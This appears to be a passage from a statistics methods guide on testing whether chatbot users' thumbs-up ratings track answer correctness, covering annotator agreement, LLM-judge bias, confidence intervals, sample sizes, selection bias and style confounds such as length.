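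Two people should label each answer separately, and a third should settle any disagreement. Ren and colleagues had three annotators label the same 200 conversations, and the lead annotator decided disputed cases. One annotator then labelled another 200 alone. Using a single annotator saves money but leaves no way to tell how many of those labels are wrong.

Even experts need enough time and evidence to label answers correctly. Huang and colleagues asked PhD-level specialists to check claims from AI-written research reports in their own fields. A quarter of the claims were hidden tests with known answers, and four out of five of these contained a planted error. The specialists judged only 60.8% of the hidden tests correctly. They then reviewed cases where an AI system disagreed with the current label and decided which side had better evidence. After four rounds, with increasingly capable systems,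 accuracy on the hidden tests reached 90.9%.

These claims were much harder to check than the name of a country's capital, and some took hours. But the results suggest that the third checker should compare the first two checkers' evidence instead of just casting a deciding vote. They also show the value of hidden tests, which can reveal mistakes that two checkers share.

Checkers should record their sources and reasons for each label so that someone else can challenge it later. They should also record the date on which the answer had to be true, normally the day the user received it. Suppose a user asks in March who runs a company, and the company appoints a new chief executive in May. A checker working in June should judge the answer by the facts in March. If the chatbot named someone who had left the previous year, the answer is incorrect, even though it was once true.

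### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

Two checkers who each label most answers true will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa measures how much their agreement exceeds chance. It is 1 when they always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance.

Suppose two checkers label 100 answers, and each calls 80 of them correct:

| | Second checker: correct | Second checker: incorrect |
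|---|---|---|
| **First checker: correct** | 75 | 5 |
| **First checker: incorrect** | 5 | 15 |

They agree on 90 answers. If each had assigned the same number of labels at random, both would have said "correct" 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8) and "incorrect" 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2), for a chance agreement of 68%. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the most that was possible:

(0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.69

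On a widely used scale, kappa values from 0.61 to 0.80 count as "substantial" agreement. Agreement of 90% can be much less impressive when errors are rare. If two checkers each call 95 of 100 answers correct and agree on 90, they don't both call any answer incorrect, and kappa is slightly below zero. Researchers should therefore report kappa along with the percentage.

The annotators in *Halluscoring 2026* reached a kappa between 0.94 and 0.98 for each of 17 models. Ren and colleagues' annotators reached only 0.59 on a three-person version of kappa. The tasks differed, but one likely reason for the gap is that the *Halluscoring* annotators were given verified answers and supporting evidence, while Ren and colleagues' annotators judged answers to whatever users had asked.

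Agreement between checkers also gives a rough idea of how many labels are wrong. If two checkers make independent mistakes at the same rate and disagree on 10% of answers, each is wrong about 5% of the time. The true rate is higher if they tend to make the same mistakes.

### How wrong labels shrink the result

Labelling errors put some true answers in the group labelled false and some false answers in the group labelled true. This makes the groups more alike, so the measured difference in approval between them shrinks.

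Take the earlier example of 80,000 correct and 20,000 incorrect answers, where every user gives a rating and approval is 90% and 70%. If 10% of the labels are wrong at random, the checkers' groups look like this:

| | Really correct | Really incorrect | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled correct | 72,000 | 2,000 | 89.5% |
| Labelled incorrect | 8,000 | 18,000 | 76.2% |

The difference in approval falls from 20 points to about 13, mostly because nearly a third of the answers labelled incorrect (second row) are really correct. The problem gets worse as chatbots improve. If 95% of answers were correct and 10% of labels were still wrong, most of the answers labelled incorrect would really be correct, and the 20-point difference would appear as about 6 points.

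Researchers can reverse this shrinkage if they know how often each label is right. In the example, 97.3% of "correct" labels and 69.2% of "incorrect" labels are right. Adding these shares and subtracting 1 gives 0.665, and dividing the observed 13.3 points by 0.665 gives the true 20 points. The correction works only if labelling mistakes are unrelated to ratings.

If labelling errors are related to the ratings, they can shift the result in either direction. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) shows how this can happen even when the errors cancel out on average. Suppose a study has equal numbers of thumbs-up and thumbs-down answers, and the labels make the thumbs-up answers look 5 percentage points more accurate than they are and the thumbs-down answers 5 points less. The estimate of the chatbot's overall accuracy would be right, but the measured gap between the two groups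 would be 10 points too large.

### Using an LLM judge

Human checking is slow and expensive, so researchers often use an LLM judge. Before relying on one, they should compare its labels with experts' labels on a random sample of the same chatbot's answers. The experts should not see the judge's labels, or they may just agree with them.

An AI judge can agree well with human labels. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), a judge based on GPT-4o had the right answer to each question. Two of the researchers also labelled 235 responses. The judge agreed with one of them on 90.2% of responses (kappa 0.81) and with the other on 86.0% (kappa 0.73).

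A newer model does not guarantee such results. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), GPT-5.4 scored a student policy assistant's answers from 0 to 2, with access to the policy text the assistant had used. Its kappa with human raters was 0.40 for whether answers kept to that text, but only 0.14 for whether they were correct. It also gave higher correctness scores than the humans did, averaging 1.44 compared with 1.24.

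Judges can also be too strict. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a judge agreed with human evaluators on 88.3% of answers about Korean law, but it tended to reject valid answers that gave more detail than a short official reference. In contrast, *SLMJury* (2026) found that its three best small judges made 60–65% of their errors by accepting wrong answers. Researchers therefore need to know whether their own judge is too strict or too lenient, and on which kinds of answers.

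### When a judge fails to prefer the corrected answer

In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) tested how well an LLM judge recognizes that another model has fixed a mistake. They took 500 difficult requests, mostly about programming, mathematics and logic, with answers from OpenAI's o3 model. They then had Gemini 3 Flash plant an error in each answer in four ways, making 2,000 flawed answers:

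- **Reversing cause and effect:** higher interest rates cause inflation, instead of inflation leading the central bank to raise rates.
- **Leaving out something crucial:** a database command for deleting inactive accounts loses its condition and deletes every account.
- **Swapping a name:** the answer recommends the wrong programming library.
- **Reversing the logic:** a program proceeds only if the user is not an administrator, instead of only if the user is one.

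Human annotators checked 64 of the flawed answers and confirmed that 92% were now invalid.

Two models then tried to improve the flawed answers, with or without feedback. The model that planted the error simulated this feedback by writing a short message explaining how to fix it. Gemini 3 Flash fixed 95.6% of the errors with feedback and 86.3% without it. Feedback raised the smaller Qwen3-8B's rate from 49% to 81% according to the detailed results, or from 43% to 78% according to the main text.

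The researchers also tried messages that said only that the answer was wrong, which is close to what a company might learn from a thumbs down. These messages raised the share of errors fixed by about 3 percentage points for the larger model and 10 for the smaller one. But the simulated complaints were always about a real error, while a user may click thumbs down for many other reasons.

The researchers repeated the test with 1,000 complaints from real conversations, after using a model to filter out those that reflected personal preferences. Feedback raised the larger model's success rate from 70% to 89% and the smaller model's from 26% to 53%. These figures are less certain because a language model decided whether each problem had been fixed. Its decisions agreed well with human annotators on the planted errors (kappa = 0.81) but poorly on the real complaints (kappa = 0.24).

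The researchers then looked only at cases where the revision made with feedback had fixed the problem and the one made without it had not. They asked Gemini 3.1 Pro, acting as a judge, which of the two revisions was better:

| Problem | Model that revised the answer | Cases | Judge preferred the fixed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted error | Gemini 3 Flash | 205 | 54.6% |
| Planted error | Qwen3-8B | 574 | 80.8% |
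| Real complaint | Gemini 3 Flash | 215 | 34.0% |
| Real complaint | Qwen3-8B | 274 | 54.0% |

Yet when the judge compared an original answer with a flawed but otherwise almost identical copy, it chose the original at least 96% of the time. It could usually recognize the errors, but often overlooked them when the two answers also differed in other ways. Revisions made without feedback contained more changes to style, and the researchers concluded that the judge favoured those changes. A judge that passes a test with nearly identical texts may therefore do badly on ordinary answers.

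A second explanation is that judges struggle with the same problems as the models they judge. When Gemini 3 Flash judged the smaller model's revisions, it chose the fixed answer 88% of the time for errors it could fix without help, but only 72% for errors it needed feedback to fix. If this applies more widely, LLM judges are least reliable on the questions that similar chatbots get wrong, which matter most in a study of ratings.

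The experiment does not show that judges would be equally bad at assigning true/false labels, because the judge had no reference answer and its instructions asked it to consider clarity, completeness and tone as well as accuracy. When the researchers told the judge what the fix was and asked only whether the revision included it, its decisions on planted errors matched the annotators' well. Researchers who use a judge to label correctness should give it a reliable answer and ask only about truth.

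### When the judge and the users like the same style

A judge's errors do the most harm when the judge is biased toward the same features as users. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), five models compared pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and the other with formatting such as headings and bullet points. On a sample of 30 pairs, four of the models chose the formatted version 73–97% of the time, while two human annotators chose it 57% of the time. If a chatbot's users also like formatting, the judge's labels will match their ratings more often, even if the users can't recognize errors.

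Suppose a chatbot gives 5,000 polished answers and 5,000 plain ones, and 80% of each are correct. Users approve of 90% of the polished answers and 70% of the plain ones, whether or not they are correct, so correct and incorrect answers have the same overall approval rate. The judge wrongly marks 500 incorrect polished answers as true and 500 correct plain answers as false.

This judge would do well in a validation study. It labels 90% of the answers correctly, its kappa with perfect labels is 0.69, and it correctly estimates that 80% of the chatbot's answers are correct. But the answers it labels correct have an approval rate of 81%, compared with 75% for those it labels incorrect. This 6-point difference arises entirely because the judge and the users both favor polished answers, and with 10,000 answers it would be highly statistically significant.

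Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, averaged the scores of six LLM judges on 860 student essays about four topics. The kappa with human raters was 0.66. The judges' scores differed significantly between topics (p = 0.0002), but the human scores for the same essays did not (p = 0.47).

### Correcting the judge with a small expert sample

Prediction-powered inference uses a small set of expert labels to correct a large set of labels from a judge. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the basic formula, which subtracts the judge's average error on the expert-labelled answers from its average label on all the answers. In a study of ratings, researchers should do this separately for thumbs-up and thumbs-down answers, because the judge's errors create a false link between rating and correctness when they differ between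 the two groups.

In the example above, 8,000 answers have a thumbs up and 2,000 have a thumbs down:

| | Judge's share correct | Judge's average error | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up | 81.25% | 1.25 points too high | 80% |
| Thumbs down | 75% | 5 points too low | 80% |

After the correction, thumbs-up answers are no more likely to be correct than thumbs-down ones. Users approved of 80% of the correct answers (6,400 of 8,000) and 80% of the incorrect ones (1,600 of 2,000). The researchers could make this correction without knowing that polish caused the judge's errors, because the expert labels show how far off the judge was in each group.

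The experts' sample must be random within each group. If they label only the answers that look doubtful, the judge's average error in the sample will not match its error overall. Researchers also cannot use the same sample to improve the judge's instructions, because the judge would then look more accurate than it is on other answers.

Arawjo recommends at least 30 expert labels per group. Thirty would be far too few in this example, because the correction for thumbs-down answers would have a margin of error of about 11 points, compared with about 3 points for 400 labels. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) suggests having experts label 5–10% of the data, but they may need to label a much larger share of the thumbs-down answers when those are scarce.

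Adding the judge's labels to the experts' still improves precision, by an amount that depends on the squared correlation between the two. According to Arawjo, if the squared correlation is 0.4, a group with 300 judge scores and 30 human labels gives about as much precision as 47 human labels alone. If it is below 0.2, the judge adds too little to be worth using. Arawjo advises always making the correction, however well the judge agrees with the experts. In simulations with yes/no labels, skipping it could produce false positives about 37% of the time, instead of the intended 5%, at a kappa of 0.81.

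*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (Egami and Shin, 2026) proposes a method that needs no expert labels. It combines at least three imperfect sets of labels, for example from different language models, and uses the pattern of agreement among them to estimate how often each set is wrong. The method assumes that the models make mistakes independently of one another on texts with the same true label and the same measured features, such as length. If all the models favour polished answers and the researchers have not measured polish, the models' shared mistakes will look like agreement on the truth.

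## Calculating the association and its uncertainty

Suppose researchers draw 1,000 factual questions at random from a chatbot's logs and obtain a thumbs rating and a gold label for each reply. The chatbot attempted 900 of the questions, and the researchers set the other 100 aside. The invented results for the 900 attempted answers look like this:

| | Thumbs up | Thumbs down | Total | Share up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
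| Correct answers | 576 | 144 | 720 | 80% |
| Incorrect answers | 135 | 45 | 180 | 75% |
| All answers | 711 | 189 | 900 | 79% |

To keep the arithmetic simple, we first assume that each answer comes from a different user and question, and that every correctness label is right. Wrong labels would weaken the measured association.

### Four measures of the link

The simplest measure is the difference in approval between correct and incorrect answers. Users approved of 576 of the 720 correct answers (80%) and 135 of the 180 incorrect ones (75%), a difference of 5 percentage points. A company can also use this difference to predict how overall approval would change with accuracy. If the chatbot's accuracy rose by 10 percentage points and users kept rating correct and incorrect answers as they do now, overall approval would rise by only half a point.

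The odds ratio compares odds instead of shares. The odds of a thumbs up are 576/144 = 4 for correct answers and 135/45 = 3 for incorrect ones, so the odds ratio is 4/3, or 1.33. Correct answers are only about 7% more likely to get a thumbs up (80/75 = 1.07), not 33%. The odds ratio is harder to grasp than the difference in shares, but the usual regression for yes/no outcomes estimates the odds ratio.

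The phi coefficient is the ordinary correlation between two yes/no variables, and runs from −1 to 1. To calculate it, researchers multiply the two cells where rating and label agree, subtract the product of the two cells where they disagree, and divide by the square root of the product of the four totals:

phi = (576 × 45 − 144 × 135) / √(720 × 180 × 711 × 189) ≈ 0.05

Phi is easy to compare with other correlations, and it shows how close the thumbs ratings come to matching the gold labels exactly. An exact match would give a phi of 1, and 0.05 is far below that.

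Researchers can also pick one correct and one incorrect answer at random and ask which has the better rating. The correct answer wins if it has a thumbs up and the incorrect one a thumbs down, which happens 20% of the time (0.80 × 0.25). It loses 15% of the time (0.20 × 0.75). In the remaining 65% of pairs the ratings are the same, and each tie counts as half a win:

0.20 + 0.65 / 2 = 0.525

This number is the "area under the curve", or AUC. *Receiver operating characteristic (ROC) movies, universal ROC (UROC) curves* (2019) defines it the same way, with ties settled at random. Random ratings would score 0.5, and perfect ratings would score 1. The AUC is most useful for comparing thumbs ratings with ratings on a finer scale, such as 1 to 100 or an LLM judge's scores, because it only requires that the ratings can be ordered from worse to better.

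Someone reading the dashboard may also want to know how likely an answer is to be correct, given its rating. In the example, 81% of the answers with a thumbs up are correct (576 of 711), compared with 76% of those with a thumbs down (144 of 189). Since 80% of all the answers are correct, a thumbs up raises the probability that an answer is correct by about one percentage point. These percentages depend on the chatbot's overall accuracy, so researchers can't apply them to a product with a different accuracy.

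### Why phi has a ceiling

Phi can reach 1 only if the share of correct answers equals the share of answers that users like. Suppose another chatbot is right 95% of the time and users like 80% of its answers. Out of 1,000 answers, 50 are incorrect and 200 have a thumbs down. Even if users give every incorrect answer a thumbs down, the other 150 must go to correct answers.

In that best case, 80% of all answers are both correct and liked. If ratings and correctness were unrelated, the figure would be 76% (0.95 × 0.80). Phi divides the 4-point gap by a number that depends only on the two shares:

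highest possible phi = (0.80 − 0.76) / √(0.95 × 0.05 × 0.80 × 0.20) ≈ 0.46

*A Linear Relationship between Correlation and Cohen's Kappa for Binary Data* (2024) gives a shorter formula for the same ceiling, √((0.80 × 0.05) / (0.20 × 0.95)). Phi also has a floor, which for this chatbot is about −0.11, even if users approve of every incorrect answer. A phi of −0.1 would therefore look negligible but be close to the worst possible result.

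Of the 900 answers, 80% are correct and 79% have a thumbs up, so phi could have reached 0.97, and the ceiling does not explain why it is low. The ceiling does matter when researchers compare products. A phi of 0.3 is about two-thirds of the maximum for the chatbot that is right 95% of the time, but less than a third of the maximum for the chatbot in the running example.

Phi can also fall when users rate correct and incorrect answers just as they did before. If the chatbot in the running example improved until 95% of its answers were correct, and users still approved of 80% of correct answers and 75% of incorrect ones, phi would drop from 0.049 to 0.027. The difference in approval, the odds ratio and the AUC would stay the same.

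*Measuring Dependence between Events* (Pohle, Dimitriadis and Wermuth, 2024) argues for these reasons that researchers should not use phi to measure how strongly two events go together. Its example is a smallpox epidemic in Leicester in 1892–93, in which 197 of 199 vaccinated patients recovered, compared with 139 of 158 unvaccinated patients. The odds of recovery were more than 13 times as high with vaccination, yet phi was only 0.23, because most people in both groups recovered.

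They recommend two alternatives. Cole's coefficient divides a positive phi by its ceiling and a negative phi by the size of its floor, so a perfect link always scores 1 or −1. Yule's Q is the odds ratio minus 1, divided by the odds ratio plus 1, and it also ranges from −1 to 1. For the smallpox data, Cole's coefficient is 0.83 and Yule's Q is 0.86. For the 900 answers, they are 0.05 and 0.14.

Pohle and colleagues still consider phi suitable for judging how nearly two events coincide, which is what a company wants to know if it hopes to use thumbs in place of gold labels. For the chatbot with the ceiling of 0.46, three-quarters of the thumbs down would go to correct answers even if users caught every mistake. Unlike Cole's coefficient, phi reflects this limitation. It is sensible to report phi with its ceiling, alongside the difference in approval and the odds ratio.

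### Why the odds ratio survives some kinds of selection

Researchers rarely have a simple random sample. They may check only some of the answers, or use ratings from people who chose to click. The table shows what happens to the three measures if researchers keep only part of the 900 answers.

| Answers kept | Correct: up / down | Incorrect: up / down | Difference | Phi | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
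| All 900 | 576 / 144 | 135 / 45 | 5.0 points | 0.049 | 1.33 |
| A quarter of the correct answers and all the incorrect ones | 144 / 36 | 135 / 45 | 5.0 points | 0.060 | 1.33 |
| A third of the thumbs up and all the thumbs down | 192 / 144 | 45 / 45 | 7.1 points | 0.059 | 1.33 |

Keeping fewer correct answers changes phi but not the difference, because the approval rate within each group stays the same. Keeping fewer thumbs-up ratings changes both. The odds ratio stays at 1.33 in every row.

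Jiang and Ding (2016), in *The Directions of Selection Bias*, use a general rule for this. The odds ratio in the sample equals the true odds ratio multiplied by a selection factor, which depends on how likely each kind of answer is to enter the sample:

selection factor = (chance for correct, up × chance for incorrect, down) / (chance for correct, down × chance for incorrect, up)

The factor is 1 whenever selection depends only on the rating or only on correctness. When selection depends on both, the factor can differ from 1. In the earlier example of 100,000 answers, users clicked on 5% of the correct answers they disliked and 1% of all other answers. The factor was (1% × 1%) / (5% × 1%) = 0.2, which turned a true odds ratio of 3.9 into 0.8.

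Researchers who don't know the four chances can sometimes still tell the direction of the bias. Suppose people click on 1% of the correct answers they like. Disliking an answer adds 4 percentage points to that chance and an error adds 1, so people click on 6% of the incorrect answers they dislike. The factor is (1% × 6%) / (5% × 2%) = 0.6, and a true odds ratio of 3.9 would appear as 2.3. Jiang and Ding prove that the sample odds ratio can't exceed the true one when dislike and error both make a click more likely and their combined effect is no more than the sum of the two. If researchers could defend those assumptions, which are hard to check, they could treat 2.3 as a lower limit.

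Selection can also depend on a third variable, such as topic. Researchers might pair each incorrect answer with a correct one on the same topic, so that medicine, for example, makes up the same share of both groups. *Graphical Models for Inference Under Outcome-Dependent Sampling* (2011) shows that after matching of this kind, the odds ratio is generally reliable only if the analysis accounts for the matching variable. The researchers should therefore compare correct and incorrect answers within each topic instead of pooling all topics in one table.

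One drawback of the odds ratio is that it does not average neatly across groups. Suppose half of a chatbot's users are generous and approve of 90% of correct answers and 60% of incorrect ones, while the other half are strict and approve of 60% and 20%. The odds ratio is 6 in both groups. If both groups receive the same mix of answers, overall approval is 75% for correct answers and 40% for incorrect ones, which gives an odds ratio of 4.5. This lower figure is not the result of bias. The difference in approval does average across the groups, at 30 points for generous users, 40 for strict users and 35 overall. Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *The role of the geometric mean in case-control studies*, warn that the overall odds ratio can even be smaller or larger than that of every subgroup. Two studies of the same users can therefore report different odds ratios because only one of them separated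 the generous raters from the strict ones.

### The 95% interval for the difference

Another random sample of 900 answers would give a somewhat different result. The standard error measures how much the difference would typically vary between samples. For two independent groups, researchers multiply each group's share of thumbs up by its share of thumbs down, divide by the number of answers in the group, add the two results and take the square root:

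standard error = √(0.80 × 0.20 / 720 + 0.75 × 0.25 / 180) ≈ 0.036, or 3.6 points

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. Here it is 5 ± 7, or about −2 to 12 points. If researchers repeated the study many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true difference.

The interval includes zero, so the data do not establish that users approve of correct answers more often. But it also includes 10 points, a clear preference for correct answers, and −2 points, a slight preference for incorrect ones. The researchers would therefore be wrong to report either a link or the absence of one. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) describes reporting no effect on the basis of a non-significant result as one of the most widespread mistakes in the scientific literature. Such a result may mean that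 the effect is tiny, or only that the study was too small or too noisy to detect it.

The odds ratio leads to the same conclusion. Its 95% interval runs from about 0.91 to 1.96, and 1 would mean no association.

Most of the uncertainty comes from the 180 incorrect answers. If the researchers checked a million more correct answers and no more incorrect ones, the margin of error would shrink only from 7.0 to 6.3 points.

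The interval is unreliable when a group is very small. If a study found ten incorrect answers and all ten had a thumbs up, the formula would give that group a standard error of zero, implying no uncertainty. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, tested this type of interval on simulated scores and found that with 100 data points, intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. For ten thumbs up out of ten, the Wilson interval runs from about 72% to 100%.

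### When the same user or question appears more than once

The formula above treats the 900 ratings as independent, but some users rate many answers, and a user who liked the last answer is more likely to like the next. So ten ratings from one person provide less information about users in general than ten ratings from ten people.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends clustered standard errors for a similar problem in AI tests, where several questions refer to the same passage of text. The calculation adds a correction to the usual standard error for every pair of results in the same cluster, so the standard error grows when results in a cluster tend to lie on the same side of the average. On DROP, a reading test with about 16 questions per passage, the clustered standard error was three times the usual one. On RACE-H, which has about three questions per passage, it was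 10% larger. *evalci* (2026) is free software that does these calculations for tests of AI models.

Repeated ratings by the same user can make the interval for a difference between two groups either wider or narrower. Suppose the 900 ratings come from 90 users who gave ten each, and any two ratings by the same user have a correlation of 0.2. If 72 of the users saw only correct answers and 18 saw only incorrect ones, the interval would widen to about −7 to 17 points. With only 18 people in the second group, a few strict raters could produce the whole difference. But if every user rated eight correct answers and two incorrect ones, each person's generosity would raise approval of both kinds of answer equally and would not affect the difference. The interval would then narrow slightly, to about −1 to 11 points.

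Repeated questions usually widen the confidence interval. A chatbot that gets a question wrong once will often get it wrong again, so most ratings of its answers to that question fall in the same group, and the question's effect on ratings mostly doesn't cancel out when the correct and incorrect groups are compared. If the 180 incorrect answers concerned only 18 questions, the researchers would have learned how users react to 18 mistakes, and one that was unusually easy to spot could sway the result.

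### The regression equation

When ratings cluster by both user and question, researchers can use mixed-effects logistic regression. It estimates the link between correctness and approval while allowing some users to be more generous than others and some questions to attract more approval. In words:

log odds of a thumbs up = baseline + effect of a correct answer + this user's generosity + this question's appeal

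In symbols, for user *i* and question *j*:

log(pᵢⱼ / (1 − pᵢⱼ)) = β₀ + β₁Cᵢⱼ + uᵢ + vⱼ

Here pᵢⱼ is the probability of a thumbs up, and Cᵢⱼ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. The user term uᵢ is positive for generous raters and negative for strict ones, and the question term vⱼ is positive for questions whose answers tend to get generous ratings. The model treats the user and question terms as draws from bell-shaped distributions centered on zero and estimates the widths of those distributions, instead of estimating each term freely.

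Without the user and question terms, the equation reproduces the 900-answer table. The baseline β₀ is the log odds for incorrect answers, log 3 ≈ 1.10. The coefficient β₁ is log 4 − log 3 ≈ 0.29. Raising *e*, the base of natural logarithms, to the power β₁ gives the odds ratio of 1.33.

With those terms included, β₁ describes how the odds change for a given user and question. It will usually be larger than the figure from a simple table, for the same reason that the odds ratio above was 6 for generous and strict users separately but 4.5 when they were combined. To convert it to a difference in approval, researchers can use the model to predict each user's approval of correct and incorrect answers, then average the differences.

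Differences between raters can be large. In *Too Late to Prune* (2026), four people rated creative proposals by teams. After allowing for the experimental conditions and tasks, differences between raters accounted for 54% of the remaining variation, and differences between teams accounted for about 10%. Clusters can also be papers rather than people. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which compared human and AI reviews of scientific papers, about a quarter of the variation in the log odds was between papers.

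The equation assumes that generous users are no more likely than strict ones to receive correct answers. If generous users receive more correct answers because they ask easier questions, β₁ will partly reflect their generosity. Researchers can reduce this problem by adding each user's share of correct answers to the equation. They can also let the effect of correctness vary between users.

According to *NIST's New Report*, a 2026 summary of work by the US standards agency, mixed-effects models can give narrower intervals than simple averages in AI testing, but they rely on more assumptions, only some of which researchers can check. They also need repeated ratings from each user, because a model can't separate a user's generosity from the quality of the answer if that user clicked only once. The Google study of software developers had only about one click for every two people. With such data,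 clustered standard errors are safer if there are enough clusters, but Bowyer and colleagues found that they too were unreliable in small samples.

### How many answers it takes to detect a link

Before they start, researchers should decide how many answers to check, based on the smallest difference they want to detect. By convention, they accept a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none, and want an 80% chance of finding a difference that large if it exists.

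Suppose they want to detect 80% approval of correct answers against 70% approval of incorrect ones. The number needed in each group is approximately:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.70 × 0.30) / 0.10² ≈ 290

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. A slightly more detailed formula in *Outcome measurements in orthopedic*, a guide for medical researchers, gives 293.

The formula divides by the square of the difference, so halving the difference roughly quadruples the required sample. Detecting the difference in the running example, 80% against 75%, would take about 1,090 answers per group. With 720 correct and 180 incorrect answers, the invented study had only about a 29% chance of detecting a true difference of 5 points and about a 76% chance of detecting one of 10 points.

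These numbers assume independent ratings. If clustering doubles the square of the standard error, researchers need twice as many answers.

### Testing whether the difference is too small to matter

An equivalence test can show that a difference is smaller than some limit if the study is large enough, though no study can prove that the difference is exactly zero. The researchers first choose a margin, the smallest difference that would matter to them. Tomek and colleagues say that there is no universal rule for choosing it and advise researchers to state and justify their choice. A margin of 5 points would mean that the researchers in the example see little practical use in ratings that raise the chance of a correct answer from 80% to only 81%. They should choose the margin before seeing the results, because otherwise they could pick one just wide enough to pass the test.

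The usual method is to run two one-sided tests, which Lakens (2017) explains for psychologists in *Equivalence Tests*. One checks whether the data rule out a true difference of +5 points or higher, and the other checks whether they rule out a difference of −5 points or lower. If both tests are significant at the 5% level, the researchers can conclude that the difference lies within the margin.

In the running example, the estimate is 10 points above the lower limit, or 2.8 standard errors, which gives a p-value of about 0.002. The researchers can therefore rule out that users prefer incorrect answers by 5 points or more. But the estimate equals the upper limit, so the p-value for the other test is 0.5. They can't rule out that users prefer correct answers by 5 points or more, so the equivalence test fails.

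The 90% confidence interval leads to the same conclusion. Researchers declare equivalence if the whole interval lies within the margin, and here it runs from about −1 to 11 points. They use 90% instead of 95% because each test allows a 5% risk at one end of the interval. The true difference can't be beyond both limits of the margin at once, so the overall risk of wrongly declaring equivalence is still no more than 5%.

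Now suppose the true difference is zero and users approve of 80% of both groups. *Sealed Envelope's Power (sample size) calculators* use a formula that gives the following number per group for a margin of 5 points:

2 × (1.645 + 1.28)² × 0.80 × 0.20 / 0.05² ≈ 1,100

The 1.645 comes from the 5% risk in each one-sided test. The 1.28 is larger than the 0.84 used for detecting a difference because the study must pass both tests. An 80% chance of passing both requires the chance of failing each to be no more than about 10%.

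The equivalence test needs almost four times as many answers per group as the test for finding a difference (1,100 versus 290), mostly because the first calculation uses 5 points and the second uses 10. With a margin of 10 points, the equivalence test would need about 275 answers per group. A worked example from UC Davis Health, with a 10-point margin and a success rate of 85%, gives 219.

The figure of 1,100 is also a best case because it assumes that the true difference is zero. *Penn State's Sample Size and Power* notes that most researchers make this assumption and that it may be unrealistic. If users approved of 80% of correct answers and 78% of incorrect ones, the study would have to distinguish a 2-point difference from a 5-point one, which would take about 2,300 answers per group.

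### Checking more of the suspected errors

Because incorrect answers are scarce, researchers sampling at random would have to check about 5,500 answers to find 1,100 incorrect ones if the chatbot is right 80% of the time, and about 22,000 if it is right 95% of the time. Most of that work would go into confirming correct answers, which add little precision.

Human checkers can find errors with less work if an LLM judge first flags answers that may be wrong. They can then label a larger share of the flagged answers than of the rest. The judge's input should exclude the ratings, and the checkers should not know which answers the judge flagged.

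Suppose a chatbot has 20,000 rated answers, of which 1,000 are incorrect. The judge flags 2,000 answers, including 700 of the errors. The checkers label all the flagged answers and a random tenth of the other 18,000, or 3,800 answers in total:

| | Errors in the logs | Errors the checkers find | Approval of these errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 700 | 700 | 70% |
| Not flagged | 300 | 30 | 90% |

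They find 730 errors. If they had checked 3,800 answers at random, they would have expected to find 190.

In this example, users approve of the errors that the judge missed more often than the errors it caught, which is plausible because a subtle mistake can escape both the judge and the user. The raw sample contains too few of these missed errors. Overall, the 730 errors have an approval rate of 71%. If users approve of 80% of correct answers, whether flagged or not, the difference appears to be 9 points.

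To correct this, the researchers can use the same inverse weighting as for unprompted clicks. Flagged answers count once and unflagged answers count ten times, so the 30 unflagged errors represent all 300. The weighted approval rate for incorrect answers is 0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 90% = 76%, and the difference falls to 4 points. The odds ratio needs the same correction because an incorrect answer's chance of selection was related to whether users liked it. It is about 1.65 without weights and 1.26 with them.

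Weighting makes the estimate less precise, since 30 answers now determine almost a third of the result. The 730 weighted errors give about as much precision as 440 errors found at random, which is still more than twice the 190 that the same amount of random checking would have found. Researchers can't save money by skipping the unflagged answers, because the study would then measure only how users react to the kinds of mistakes the judge can recognize.

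## Separating correctness from length, humour, tone and refusal

In the 900-answer example, users approved of correct answers 5 percentage points more often than incorrect ones. That difference may overstate or understate how much the errors themselves mattered to users, because correct and incorrect answers can also differ in length, tone and layout. If a chatbot makes most of its mistakes in long, cheerful answers, and users like such answers, they will often approve of the incorrect ones even if they dislike being misinformed.

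Researchers can examine whether style affects ratings by coding the style of every answer. Coders should not see the rating or the gold label, since either could influence judgments such as whether an answer is friendly. Refusals, which checkers code separately from correct and incorrect answers, can also distort the result.

### Length and formatting

A program can measure an answer's length by counting words. Twenty extra words double a 20-word answer but barely change a 500-word one, so researchers should use the logarithm of the count, which rises by the same amount each time the count doubles. The program can also count headings, bold phrases and lists.

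Some users may like a long answer because it contains more of what they asked for, or because they take detail as a sign of care. Others would prefer a shorter one.

Much of the evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users enter a prompt, compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site ranks models by a strength score, which a logistic regression estimates from their wins and losses. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) adds length, headings, bold text and lists to this regression as features. Each feature is the difference between the two answers' values divided by the sum of those values, so a gap of 20 words counts for more between short answers than between long ones. The new strength scores estimate how the models would compare if their answers had the same length and formatting.

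Length mattered far more than formatting. Its coefficient was 0.249, so each one-unit increase on the normalized scale multiplied the odds of winning by about 1.28. The coefficients for lists, headings and bold text were all about 0.03 or less. When the researchers left length out, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, because answers with more lists also tend to be longer. In a study that codes only formatting, a preference for long answers could therefore look like a preference for bullet points. The adjustment also changed the rankings. GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th place and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

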